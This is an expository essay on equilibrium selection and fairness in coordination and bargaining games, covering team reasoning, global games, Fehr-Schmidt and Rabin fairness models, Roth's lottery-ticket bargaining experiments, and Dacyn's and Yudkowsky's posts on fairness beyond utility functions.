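If Ann follows the 1988 book and Ben follows the 1995 theory, she takes the risky action and he plays safe, so she gets 0 and he gets 8. Choosing a principle is therefore the same game over again, with the principles in place of the actions and the same payoffs. Each player should use payoff dominance only if they are more than 7/8 sure that the other will. One could look for a higher principle to choose between the two, but both players would have to share that one as well. (Whether such chains of principles or values have to end somewhere is a separate problem.)

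A small change to the game shows why payoff dominance is hard to justify to a single player. Suppose each player gets an extra 3 whenever the other plays safe. Both playing safe now pays 10 each, and both taking the risky action still pays 9 each, so payoff dominance selects the safe equilibrium instead of the risky one. But whether Ann gets the extra 3 depends only on Ben. The safe action is still 7 better for her if he plays safe, and the risky action is still 1 better if he takes the risky action, so her threshold remains 7/8. The extra 3 therefore changes which equilibrium payoff dominance selects without changing what either player should do, given a belief about the other.

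### Asking what "we" should do

Many people feel that this reasoning misses something obvious, at least in easier games. If Ann and Ben both prefer the new file format, surely they should both use it. But a player who reasons alone first needs a belief about what the other will do. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of *team reasoning* to explain why the answer seems obvious. In these theories, Ann asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect Ben to do?". She ranks the four combinations of actions, sees that both using the new format is best for the pair, and does her part. In the game with the risky action, the same reasoning leads to the outcome in which each player gets 9.

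Team reasoning resembles a higher-order value in that people must already have preferences before anyone can ask what is best for them as a group. But it is not the same as caring about the other player. If Ann and Ben each valued the other's payoff as much as their own, the game would look like this:

| | Ben: risky | Ben: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: risky** | 18, 18 | 8, 8 |
| **Ann: safe** | 8, 8 | 14, 14 |

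There are still two strict equilibria. Ann should take the risky action if 18*p* + 8(1 − *p*) is more than 8*p* + 14(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above 3/8. Her concern for Ben has lowered the threshold a good deal, but she still needs a belief about what he will do. Even two perfect altruists, each reasoning separately, could end up in the safe equilibrium because each expected the other to play safe. Team reasoning changes who is deciding and can leave the values as they were, since Ann and Ben already agree that 9 each is the best outcome. It is therefore a poor example of a further value, though someone's values might lead them to think of themselves as part of a team.

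Team reasoning still requires beliefs when a player doubts that the other is also reasoning as a team member. Bacharach's "circumspect team reasoning" allows for this doubt. Suppose each player thinks as "we" with probability *w* and otherwise plays safe. The team's plan covers only those who think as "we". If they take the risky action, the pair gets a total of 18 with probability *w*², 8 with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*) and 14 with probability (1 − *w*)². If they play safe, the total is always 14. The risky plan has the higher expected total when *w* is above 3/4. So a team reasoner can accept more doubt than an individual with the original payoffs, but at *w* = 0.7 even a team reasoner should play safe.

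In the meeting game, a team faces the same problem as its members, because "we should meet at the station" and "we should meet at the museum" are equally good plans. Team reasoning helps only if the players also look at the labels. Then "let each of us go to the more famous place" is a better plan than tossing coins. Sometimes the team should even choose a meeting place with a lower payoff. Suppose Ann and Ben would get 10 if they met at either of two indistinguishable cafés, and 9 if they met at a park. Aiming for a café gives them only an even chance of meeting, for an average payoff of 5, so the best plan for the pair is to go to the park.

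Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, ran experiments on games with this structure, in which two of the three equilibria are interchangeable and the third is the best one for a team to aim at. They found that people reasoned more as a team when the third equilibrium gave more equal payoffs than the others, and less when the other two were better for both players, as the cafés are. So people may find it hard to give up the 10, even though they have no way to agree on a café.

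The evidence for team reasoning is also mixed. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2016) points out that team reasoning might explain much of the data on coordination, but so might a "less exotic" account in which each player responds to a guess about the other. In the experiment with X and Y, team reasoners should have ignored the ten cents and chosen X, but most pairs did not. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* adds that when payoffs differ by more than a negligible amount, there is rarely a rule that would be best for every player if all of them used it. The team then needs some way to rank outcomes that are good for different members, and could use values such as fairness to do so.

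### Beliefs about beliefs

If Ann needs a belief about what Ben will do, she has to consider that he is choosing too. His choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Game theorists call such a series a hierarchy of beliefs. They usually assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a very small departure from this assumption can leave each player with only one reasonable action.

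Suppose the risky action carries a bonus θ, which a player gets whatever the other does. The risky action then pays 9 + θ if the other player also takes it and θ if not. The safe action pays 8 or 7, as before. If θ is above 7, the risky action is best whatever the other player does, and if θ is below −1, the safe one is. Between these values the game has two strict equilibria, and θ = 0 gives the original game. Neither player knows θ exactly. They start out considering all values over a wide range equally likely, and then each sees a private estimate of θ with a small random error. So whatever Ann's estimate is, she thinks Ben's is as likely to be lower as higher.

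Anyone whose estimate is below −1 will play safe. Suppose Ann's estimate is exactly −1. There is a one-half chance that Ben's is lower, in which case he plays safe, so the chance that he takes the risky action is at most one half. At even odds, the risky action is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to her and the safe action is worth 7.5, so she plays safe too. The same is true if her estimate is slightly higher. Once both players know this, someone with a slightly higher estimate than that has the same reason to play safe, and so on. The argument stops when the estimate reaches 3, because the risky action at even odds is then worth 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, the same as the safe action. A similar argument starts from estimates above 7, where the risky action is always best, and works down to 3.

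Each player therefore takes the risky action if their estimate is above 3 and plays safe if it is below. When the true bonus is 0 and the errors are small, both play safe. This agrees with Carlsson and van Damme's general result that, with two players and two actions each, play converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. This reasoning adds no new values. Ann might be certain that θ is within 0.01 of zero, and certain that Ben is nearly as sure of it. After enough levels of what each thinks the other thinks, we still reach estimates at which playing safe is best whatever the other player does, and those remote possibilities are enough to determine her action.

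The same method does not help Ann and Ben in the original meeting game. If θ is a small bonus for going to the station, the dividing line is at zero. When the two places really are equally good, each player's estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the line, so they meet half the time, as if they had tossed coins.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that small doubts can also lead to other results. Their theorem is about rationalizable actions. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player, who in turn is responding to some belief, and so on without end. In both of this section's games, every action is rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that for any such action, a suitable small change in the player's hierarchy of beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. (They assume that for each action there are some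 conceivable payoffs that would make it best whatever the others do.)

Suppose Ann believes that the bonus is 0, believes that Ben believes this, and so on for a hundred levels, but at the next level someone is thought to believe that the bonus is 10. A person who believed that would take the risky action whatever the other player did. Someone who expected to play against that person would then take it too, and so on back to Ann. If the belief at that last level is instead that the bonus is −10, the same reasoning leads Ann to play safe.

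The change is small in that it does not affect the first hundred levels of belief, and few people could say what they believe at even the fifth. Carlsson and van Damme's random errors are more natural than this chain, which is some reason to take their result more seriously. But an observer who knew everything Ann and Ben valued, and their beliefs up to the hundredth level, still could not be sure which action either would take.

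## Dividing a sum of money: fairness as the deciding value

Dacyn's main example of values settling a choice was the Ultimatum Game. Ann gets $10 and must offer Ben some share of it. If Ben accepts, they divide the money as she proposed, and if he rejects the offer, neither gets anything. They play once and never deal with each other again.

If Ann and Ben care only about their own money, every split of the $10 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. If Ben plans to reject anything below $7, Ann gets $3 by offering $7 and nothing by offering less, so $7 is her best offer. Ben's plan is a best reply to that offer, because he accepts the only offer he receives. The same reasoning works for any other amount from $0 to $10.

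Most of these equilibria depend on threats that Ben would not want to carry out. If Ann offered him $1 anyway, he would do better to take it. Subgame perfection, a stricter test, requires a player's plan to be best after every possible move, not only the expected one. It rules out every plan to reject a positive offer. But it doesn't determine whether Ben accepts an offer of nothing, because he gets nothing either way.

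If Ann can offer any whole number of cents, two equilibria in which neither player randomizes pass the test. In one, she offers nothing and Ben accepts every offer. In the other, she offers one cent and he accepts everything except an offer of nothing. If she thinks he would accept an offer of nothing with probability *q*, making that offer is worth 10*q* to her and offering a cent is worth 9.99, so she should offer nothing only if *q* is at least 0.999. Ben is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of nothing. A secondary preference could settle his choice, but it would change the division by only one cent.

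A game in which both players decide at once leaves much more open. Ann and Ben each write down a demand, and they get what they demanded if the two amounts add up to $10 or less. Otherwise they get nothing. If she demands $7 and he demands $3, either would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Every division of the full $10 that gives both players something is therefore a strict equilibrium. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, notes that some economists since Edgeworth in 1881 have thought that bargaining like this, where either side can veto any division, is fundamentally indeterminate.

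### From fairness to values outside the utility function

In *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, Dacyn points out that the Ultimatum Game has many Pareto optimal outcomes, and sees no clear way to choose among them. Dacyn thinks it is meaningless to ask what two "perfectly rational" players would do. Real people manage to choose because they value fairness. But a utility function is supposed to contain all of an agent's values, so if Ann and Ben care about fairness, their utilities aren't just the dollar amounts, and they aren't playing a true Ultimatum Game.

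Dacyn doubts that a true Ultimatum Game exists at all, which goes further than concluding that somebody described the game badly. Dacyn concludes that human values are partly a function of how the world turns out and partly "a part of the decisionmaking process itself". On this view, some values stay outside the utility function.

As in the meeting game, however, Ann would not need such a value in the demand game if she had a belief about what Ben would write down.

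### The true Prisoner's Dilemma

Dacyn also claims that there is no "true Prisoner's dilemma". The phrase comes from *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who complained about the usual story. In that story, two prisoners each face a year in jail, and testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence but adds two years to the partner's. Readers are supposed to imagine prisoners who don't care about each other, but Yudkowsky thinks readers can't do this. Most people would rather stay silent together than go free while a partner serves three years, so the situation they imagine isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

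Yudkowsky replaced the partner with a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease that can be cured only by a substance that can also be made into paperclips. The two sides must work together to produce the substance. Each then has one chance to seize more of it, but doing so destroys some of it.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
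|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Few people would give up a billion lives to be fair to this machine. But if both sides defect, a billion fewer people survive than if both cooperate.

Dacyn objects that Yudkowsky still seems to want cooperation to be the answer, out of "symmetry and hope", and that these also look like human values. When we call something a dilemma, we ask people to resolve it with their values, but the payoffs are supposed to include those values already.

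The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor example of a choice that a utility function leaves open, however, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium, even if the players can randomize. In this version, defecting saves a billion more lives than cooperating, whatever the machine does. A value that made the humans cooperate would have to outweigh those lives, so it should be included in the payoffs.

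People who care about each other can also be in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard table in Yudkowsky's essay, each player gets a utility of 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One commenter worked out what sums of money would produce such utilities. Suppose each player weighs their own money at two thirds and the other's at one third. If a lone defector gains $10 and the other player loses $5, the defector's utility is (2 × 10 − 5)/3 = 5 and the other player's is (2 × (−5) + 10)/3 = 0, matching the table. The dilemma is impossible only when the players weigh each other's money equally with their own, because their utilities are then the same in every outcome.

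Yudkowsky's reasons for cooperating may not have been values in Dacyn's sense either. When commenters took the essay as a case for defecting, Yudkowsky apparently replied, "I didn't say I would defect." Under Dacyn's post, a commenter explained that Yudkowsky expects two players to cooperate if both follow functional decision theory and each knows that the other does. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Two such agents cooperate because each gets more of what it wants that way, even if all it wants is paperclips. Dacyn agreed that Yudkowsky expects this, but thought he also treats it as evidence that rational agents should follow the theory. Replying to a different commenter about two related theories, Dacyn suspected some motivated reasoning, with people looking for arguments that rational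 agents would cooperate because they want this to be true. Theorists could have that motive even if the agents they describe place no value on cooperation itself.

Computer programs can cooperate for similar reasons. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. A program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. If both submit this program, they get 3 each, and either would get at most 2 by submitting a different one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the logic of provability to build less fragile programs, which can cooperate with programs that aren't identical to them and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Neither Ann nor Ben needs to value fairness for this to work. But this game of choosing programs has several equilibria. In one, both submit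 a program that always defects, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

### Writing fairness into the payoffs

One objection to Dacyn's post was that the Ultimatum Game is difficult because each player's strategy depends on the other's, which has nothing to do with utility functions. This describes the demand game well, but in the Ultimatum Game Ben knows the offer before he answers. Another reader pointed out that game theorists usually treat games with several players separately, and that nobody expects single-player maximization to solve them. Dacyn accepted that this might be so outside the alignment research that the post was attacking. The second objection greatly weakens the post's premise, though it doesn't settle what Ann and Ben should do.

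The third reply was that anyone who wants fairness in the game can write it into the utility function. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known way of doing this in 1999. If Ben gets *x* and Ann gets *y*, his utility is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The weight α measures how much a player minds being behind, often called envy, and β measures how much he minds being ahead, often called guilt. Suppose Ben's envy weight is 0.5. If Ann offers him $1 and keeps $9, accepting gives him a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, so he would rather reject the offer and get 0. Accepting an offer of *s* dollars, up to half the money, gives him a utility of *s* − 0.5(10 − 2*s*) = 2*s* − 5, so he rejects anything below $2.50.

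Fairness explains why someone might turn down free money, but it removes only the most unequal splits and doesn't determine which of the others Ann and Ben will reach. Suppose Ann has the same envy weight and neither player feels guilt. Ann will give Ben up to $7.50, because her utility is then 2.50 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. By the same argument as before, every offer from $2.50 to $7.50 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In the demand game, all the divisions strictly within this range are still strict equilibria.

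Subgame perfection again removes most of the remaining equilibria in the Ultimatum Game, and Ann offers about $2.50. But Ben's utility at exactly $2.50 is 0 whether he accepts or rejects, so he is now indifferent at $2.50 instead of at $0. Adding guilt can make Ann indifferent too. With a guilt weight of 0.5, her utility is (10 − *s*) − 0.5(10 − 2*s*) = 5 for every offer *s* between $2.50 and $5 that Ben accepts. With a lower weight she offers the least he will accept, and with a higher weight she offers half.

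In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fairness can create a second equilibrium. If both players have envy and guilt weights of 0.5, the payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 2 become the following utilities.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 2.5, −2.5 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both strict equilibria. Ann should cooperate only if she is more than 90 percent sure that Ben will. Yudkowsky made a similar point about fair-minded players, writing that the key question for them is whether the other player sees the game as they do.

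In another exchange under Dacyn's post, a commenter said that agents who value fairness do better in some games, and Dacyn asked how one can compare agents with different values. Ben's envy shows why this comparison is hard. It raises his share from a cent or nothing to about $2.50. But by the formula, $2.50 is worth no more to him than rejecting the offer, because his resentment of Ann's $7.50 exactly cancels the pleasure of having the money.

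### Fairness that depends on what people meant

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on who ends up with what. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model also depends on what the players believe about each other's intentions. According to Baumann and Baumann's *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness* (2025), Rabin wanted to capture three facts about people: they give up money to help someone who is kind to them, they give up money to hurt someone who is unkind, and they do both less as the cost rises.

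In the model, Ben's kindness to Ann depends on what he gives her compared with what he could have given her, in view of what he expects her to do. More exactly, it is

(what he gives her − the equitable amount) / (the most he could give her − the least he could give her).

The equitable amount is the average of the most and the least that Ben's options could give Ann, leaving out any option he could replace with one that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. If all his options give her the same amount, his kindness is zero. Ann's utility is her ordinary payoff plus *k*(1 + *m*), where *k* is how kind she believes Ben is being to her and *m* is how kind she is being to him. If she thinks he is unkind, *k* is negative, and being kind to him lowers her utility.

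Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet, but she prefers the station and he prefers the museum. Meeting is worth 1 to whoever prefers the place and ½ to the other, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Ann is sure that Ben is going to the museum. Her best action then depends on where she thinks he expects her to be.

| | Ann goes to the museum | Ann goes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| **She thinks he expects her at the museum** | ½ | 0 |
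| **She thinks he expects her at the station** | −½ | 0 |

In the first row, Ben is going where he thinks they will meet. His only alternative would be worse for both of them, so his kindness is zero and she should join him. In the second row, he expects her at the station and deliberately stays away, even though meeting her there would be better for both of them, so his kindness is −1. If she went to the museum, she would gain ½ from meeting him but lose 1 by rewarding his unkindness, so she goes to the station.

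No table of ordinary payoffs can produce this pattern, because at most one of Ann's actions can be strictly best against a given action of Ben's. Rabin used a game of this kind to show that changing the payoffs can't turn his model into standard game theory, and Baumann and Baumann find the argument valid. They also mention later work showing that the model can be converted by using a larger game with two utility functions in lexicographic order, a primary and a secondary one, instead of a single payoff table.

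Rabin's model supports Dacyn's claim that human values don't depend only on how the world turns out, at least if we leave people's beliefs out of the description of the world. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, holds that a description of an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent. He also objects to Rabin's equilibrium concept. To check for an equilibrium, we have to ask what would happen if only one player acted differently, and Beckmann argues that this question is incompatible with defining utilities in terms of beliefs.

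Even if the model is sound, it does little to select an equilibrium. Baumann and Baumann use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. At these stakes, a player who expects kindness still prefers to defect, by 5.25 to 3.75. If we divide the payoffs by five, cooperating with a kind partner is worth 1.35 and defecting 1.25, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because each player believes the other is unkind. One of Rabin's illustrations also depends on small stakes. Farmers leave vegetables on a roadside table and rely on customers to put money in a box, but they secure the box so that the money is hard to steal.

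### What people do with real money

Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment on the Ultimatum Game in 1982. Proposers typically offered far more than the smallest possible amount, often as much as half, and responders sometimes rejected positive offers. Around 2000, a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies. The average offer was about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who hardly ever rejected low offers, and more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half.

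Rejections are better evidence than offers that people value fairness. A responder who turns down $2 in a single anonymous game gives up money and has nothing to gain later by doing so. A purely selfish proposer, however, could make a generous offer because they expect a low one to be rejected. The differences between societies could reflect either different values or different expectations. Testing theories in this way is also difficult because the players bargain over dollars, but the theories are about utilities, and nobody knows how much utility a given person gets from a dollar.

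### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the agreement depends only on the players' utilities for each possible agreement and for failing to agree. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions he thought reasonable, and this rule selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains in utility. One condition is that multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the agreement, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

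*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an early test of this condition by Nydegger and Owen in 1975. Ten pairs of students divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the difference in chip values only changes the scale of utility, so Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each. But all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both received 40 cents.

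A defender of Nash could reply that money isn't utility. In an experiment published in 1979, Roth and Malouf avoided this objection by having players bargain over lottery tickets. Each player could win a fixed prize or nothing, and a player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning. If we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0, a 40 percent chance has a utility of 0.4, however much the player dislikes risk. So a player's share of the tickets measured utility directly, and changing the prizes changed only the scale of utility.

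The players sat at separate computer terminals and could exchange messages freely, but they didn't know who their opponents were. Each played four games against different opponents. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while in eight other pairs each player knew only their own. The last two columns show player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Most tickets player 2 could get | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
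|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's rule predicts no difference between the players' shares of the tickets in any of the games. When players knew only their own prizes, they came close to this. But when both knew that one prize was three times the other, the player with the smaller prize got far more tickets, with an average difference of 34.6 percentage points. Their expected winnings would be equal if that player had 75 percent of the tickets and the other had 25 percent, a difference of 50 points. Roth reports that, in the games with known and unequal prizes, agreements tended to cluster around equal chances or equal expected winnings, and the average falls between the two.

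The utilities stayed fixed in this experiment only if each player cared only about their own prize. If player 1 resented player 2's larger prize, learning about it would change how much player 1 valued an equal division of the tickets. Fehr and Schmidt's formula would then predict the result. So the result counts against theories that leave fairness out, but it doesn't show whether fairness acted as a value or as a focal point.

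*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan that tested a different explanation, that players who know both prizes simply have more to argue about. The experimenters stated the prizes in chips, and in one condition players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. They could send the same messages about chips that earlier players had sent about dollars, yet they still tended to divide the tickets equally. Complaints about having fewer chips apparently had little effect, either because nobody cared about chips as such or because nobody expected the other player to give way.

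### When only one player knows both prizes

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected the bargaining. One player could win $20 and the other $5. Either both players knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or neither did. For half the pairs, it was common knowledge who knew what. For the rest, the instructions said only that the other player might or might not know both prizes.

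An equal division of the tickets gives the $20 player expected winnings of $10 and the $5 player $2.50. If the $20 player takes 20 percent of the tickets and the $5 player 80 percent, both expect $4. Roth reports that agreements clustered around the 20–80 division only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When the $5 player did not know the other prize, agreements clustered only around 50–50, even if the $20 player knew the prizes were unequal.

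This is evidence against the account of fairness in which players value equal expected winnings for their own sake. If the $20 players had valued them in this way, those who knew both prizes could have offered more tickets without waiting for a complaint. The $5 players may still have acted on a value, since someone with a lot of envy and little guilt would behave in much the same way. But the 20–80 division may also have been a claim that the $5 player could make only after learning the other player's prize.

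Making the claim risked disagreement. Pairs disagreed most often, in 33 percent of games, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. A $20 player who honestly doubted that the other prize was only $5 could then seem to be bluffing. Where players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached fewer agreements, so their overall expected payoff was no higher than that of $5 players who knew only their own prize.

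### Changing only what the players expect

Roth and Schoumaker proposed that the information had worked by changing what players expected their opponents to accept. To test this, they kept the prizes and information the same and varied only the players' experience. One player in each pair could win $40 and the other $10, and the computer showed both players what every demand would be worth to each of them in expected dollars.

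The players first stated their demands. If the demands were incompatible, a second stage followed in which each player either repeated their own demand or accepted the other's offer, without seeing what the other had decided. Suppose the $10 player demands 80 percent of the tickets and the $40 player demands 50 percent. The second stage then has the following possible outcomes, shown as percentages of the tickets with the $10 player's share first.

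| | $40 player repeats | $40 player accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 player repeats** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **$10 player accepts** | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |

This stage has two strict equilibria, in each of which one player repeats and the other accepts. Let *q* be the $10 player's probability that the other will repeat. For the $10 player, repeating is worth 80(1 − *q*) and accepting is worth 50, so the $10 player should repeat if *q* is below 0.375. The same calculation for the $40 player gives a limit of 0.6. If both expect the same player to repeat, that player will repeat and the other will accept.

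Each of the three groups had ten people, who played 25 games. In two of the groups, the first 15 games were secretly against a computer. In one of these groups, the computer pushed players towards a 20–80 division. It demanded 75 to 80 percent of the tickets when playing against $40 players and never gave way, but accepted any offer of at least 20 percent from $10 players. In the other, it pushed players towards 50–50 in a similar way. The third group played against one another throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played against people from their own group, and each player could see how their opponent had fared in games 11 to 15.

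| Group | Average share of tickets for the $40 player, when the pair agreed |
|---|---|
| Trained towards 20–80 | 27.3% |
| No training | 43.2% |
| Trained towards 50–50 | 49.7% |

The differences did not change significantly over the ten games. The training had created expectations, which the players then confirmed for one another. Pairs in each trained group failed to agree in 9 of their 50 games, compared with 15 in the untrained group, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

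All three groups had the same prizes and the same information, so a fixed concern for equal winnings can't explain why the $40 players got so much less in one group than in another. Playing 15 games against stubborn opponents may also have changed what people thought was fair, and the experiment can't rule this out. But a player could accept 20 percent from an opponent who seems certain to insist on 80 without changing their mind about fairness. Fairness may still explain why players in the earlier experiments were drawn to equal chances and equal expected winnings rather than, say, a 37–63 split. If so, those two divisions became focal points because they seemed fair, and the players' expectations determined which one they reached.

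## When the players disagree about what is fair

Ann and Ben have made $100 from a joint project. Both think that whoever did more work should get more money, but each sincerely believes they did more. Ann thinks a fair division is $60 for her and $40 for Ben, and Ben thinks it is the reverse. Neither gets anything unless they agree. They can't use fairness to choose a division, because each thinks a different one is fair.

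Dacyn used this example, in percentages, in a follow-up post on 21 July 2018, and suggested that the partners randomize so that each gets 40 percent on average and they fail to agree 20 percent of the time. The post gives only these figures, but they determine how often each split is used if the partners never use any split except Ann's and Ben's.

| | How often | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
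| **Ann's split** | 40% | $60 | $40 |
| **Ben's split** | 40% | $40 | $60 |
| **No deal** | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | | $40 | $40 |

They could produce these frequencies by tossing a coin to decide who proposes a split and having the other partner accept it four times in five.

Dividing the money equally every time would give each of them $50, so the arrangement loses $20 on average. This loss removes a reason to exaggerate. If the partners always settled halfway between their two ideas of fairness, Ann could raise her share from $50 to $60 by claiming $80 instead of $60, because Ben thinks she deserves $40. If each partner instead gets, on average, what the other thinks they deserve, Ann gets $40 whichever amount she claims. When she claims $80, the partners could use her split 40 percent of the time, use his 20 percent of the time, and get nothing the remaining 40 percent. Ann then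 averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = $40, while Ben's average drops to 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = $20. In general, if the two claims add up to more than the available money, the partners lose the excess on average.

### Refusing just often enough

A reader pointed out that Dacyn's suggestion resembled an older idea from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In Yudkowsky's example, two players play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both cooperate throughout, and 8 if both defect throughout. If one player defects once and both otherwise cooperate, that player gets 14 and the other gets 9. The player who gets 9 still does better than under constant defection, but Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse this deal, because anyone who knew that the agent accepts such deals would never offer it a better one.

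Refusing every deal that seems unfair can also hurt both players, since the other player may be just as sincere about what is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the fair one. A player who thinks 12 each is fair can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have got 12 by agreeing to that division.

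The 2013 post doesn't mention acceptance probabilities, but a commenter suggested using them. If the other player insists on 13 against 11, accept with a probability of 80 percent, and otherwise defect throughout. The other player then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives a similar rule for dividing $10. A responder who thinks $5 is fair, and receives an offer of *q* dollars below that, accepts with probability

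*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))<sup>1.01</sup>.

If the exponent were 1, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every low offer. The extra 0.01 makes acceptance slightly less likely, so the proposer's expected payoff falls slightly as they try to keep more. An offer of $4 has about an 83 percent chance of acceptance.

The same rule works for Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann proposes a division of the $100, and Ben thinks her fair share is $40.

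| Ann demands | Chance that Ben accepts | Ann's average | Ben's average | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | certain | $40 | $60 | $0 |
| $60 | just under 2/3 | just under $40 | about $27 | about $33 |
| $80 | just under 1/2 | just under $40 | about $10 | about $50 |

With the exponent of 1.01, Ann averages $39.84 if she demands $60 and $39.72 if she demands $80, so demanding more costs her only a few cents. But Ben's refusals cost both of them much more. If he always accepted the demand for $60, he would get $40. By refusing about a third of the time, he gives up about $13 on average to lower Ann's average by $20.

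If both partners follow this rule and toss a coin for who proposes, each averages about $33. Each would average $40 in Dacyn's arrangement, where the responder accepts four times in five. Ann then averages $48 when she proposes, which is more than Ben thinks fair, and $32 when he proposes. The lower refusal rate is safe as long as they take turns, but if Ann always proposed, she would profit from her higher claim.

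Some waste may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto optimal outcome and also give other agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions, and Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response. Refusing every unfair offer would waste even more, since two people who disagreed by one cent about the fair share would get nothing.

How often Ben needs to refuse also depends on what proposers expect from other responders. Suppose responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7. Offering $3 is then worth 7 × 0.7 = $4.90 to a proposer, slightly less than the $5 from an equal split. But if one responder in ten instead accepts with probability 0.9, the offer is worth $5.04 on average, and a proposer who can't tell responders apart should make it. Yudkowsky suggests that this could explain why people refuse low offers more often than the rule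 requires. In the experimental figures he quotes, 45 percent of responders accept $3, whereas under the rule about 71 percent would.

The rule protects the person who uses it but doesn't make that person fair. If Ann cares only about money and knows that Ben follows the rule, she will demand $40 and he will get $60. If Ben thought she deserved only $10, the same rule would lead her to demand $10. Ann can protect herself with a similar rule for proposers. When a responder will take nothing below $9 out of $10, Yudkowsky suggests offering $5 anyway, or offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that the responder averages $4.50. Each player still has to start from some idea of the fair division, and the 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of it.

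### How small the penalty can be

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, apparently Armstrong, proposed giving each player what the other thinks that player deserves. Ann and Ben would each get $40. Another commenter replied that each player's claim would then affect only the other player's share. Ann would get $40 whether her claim left Ben with $40 or $20, so her options would be tied, like those in the voucher game. The second commenter worried about "pirates", agents who break such ties in whatever way is worst for the other player.

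A small penalty breaks the tie. Suppose Ann lowers the most she will let Ben have by ten cents for every dollar by which she falls short of the $60 she thinks she deserves, and Ben does the same to her. If both get *x*, then

*x* = 40 − 0.1 × (60 − *x*),

which gives about $37.78 each. If Ann now raises her claim to $80, she gets only $35.56 and Ben gets $15.56. She therefore has a reason not to exaggerate, but the partners pay about $4.40 between them for it, on top of the $20 they were already losing. With a penalty of one cent per dollar, each gets about $39.80. The smaller the penalty, the less they waste and the weaker the reason to be honest. At zero the tie returns.

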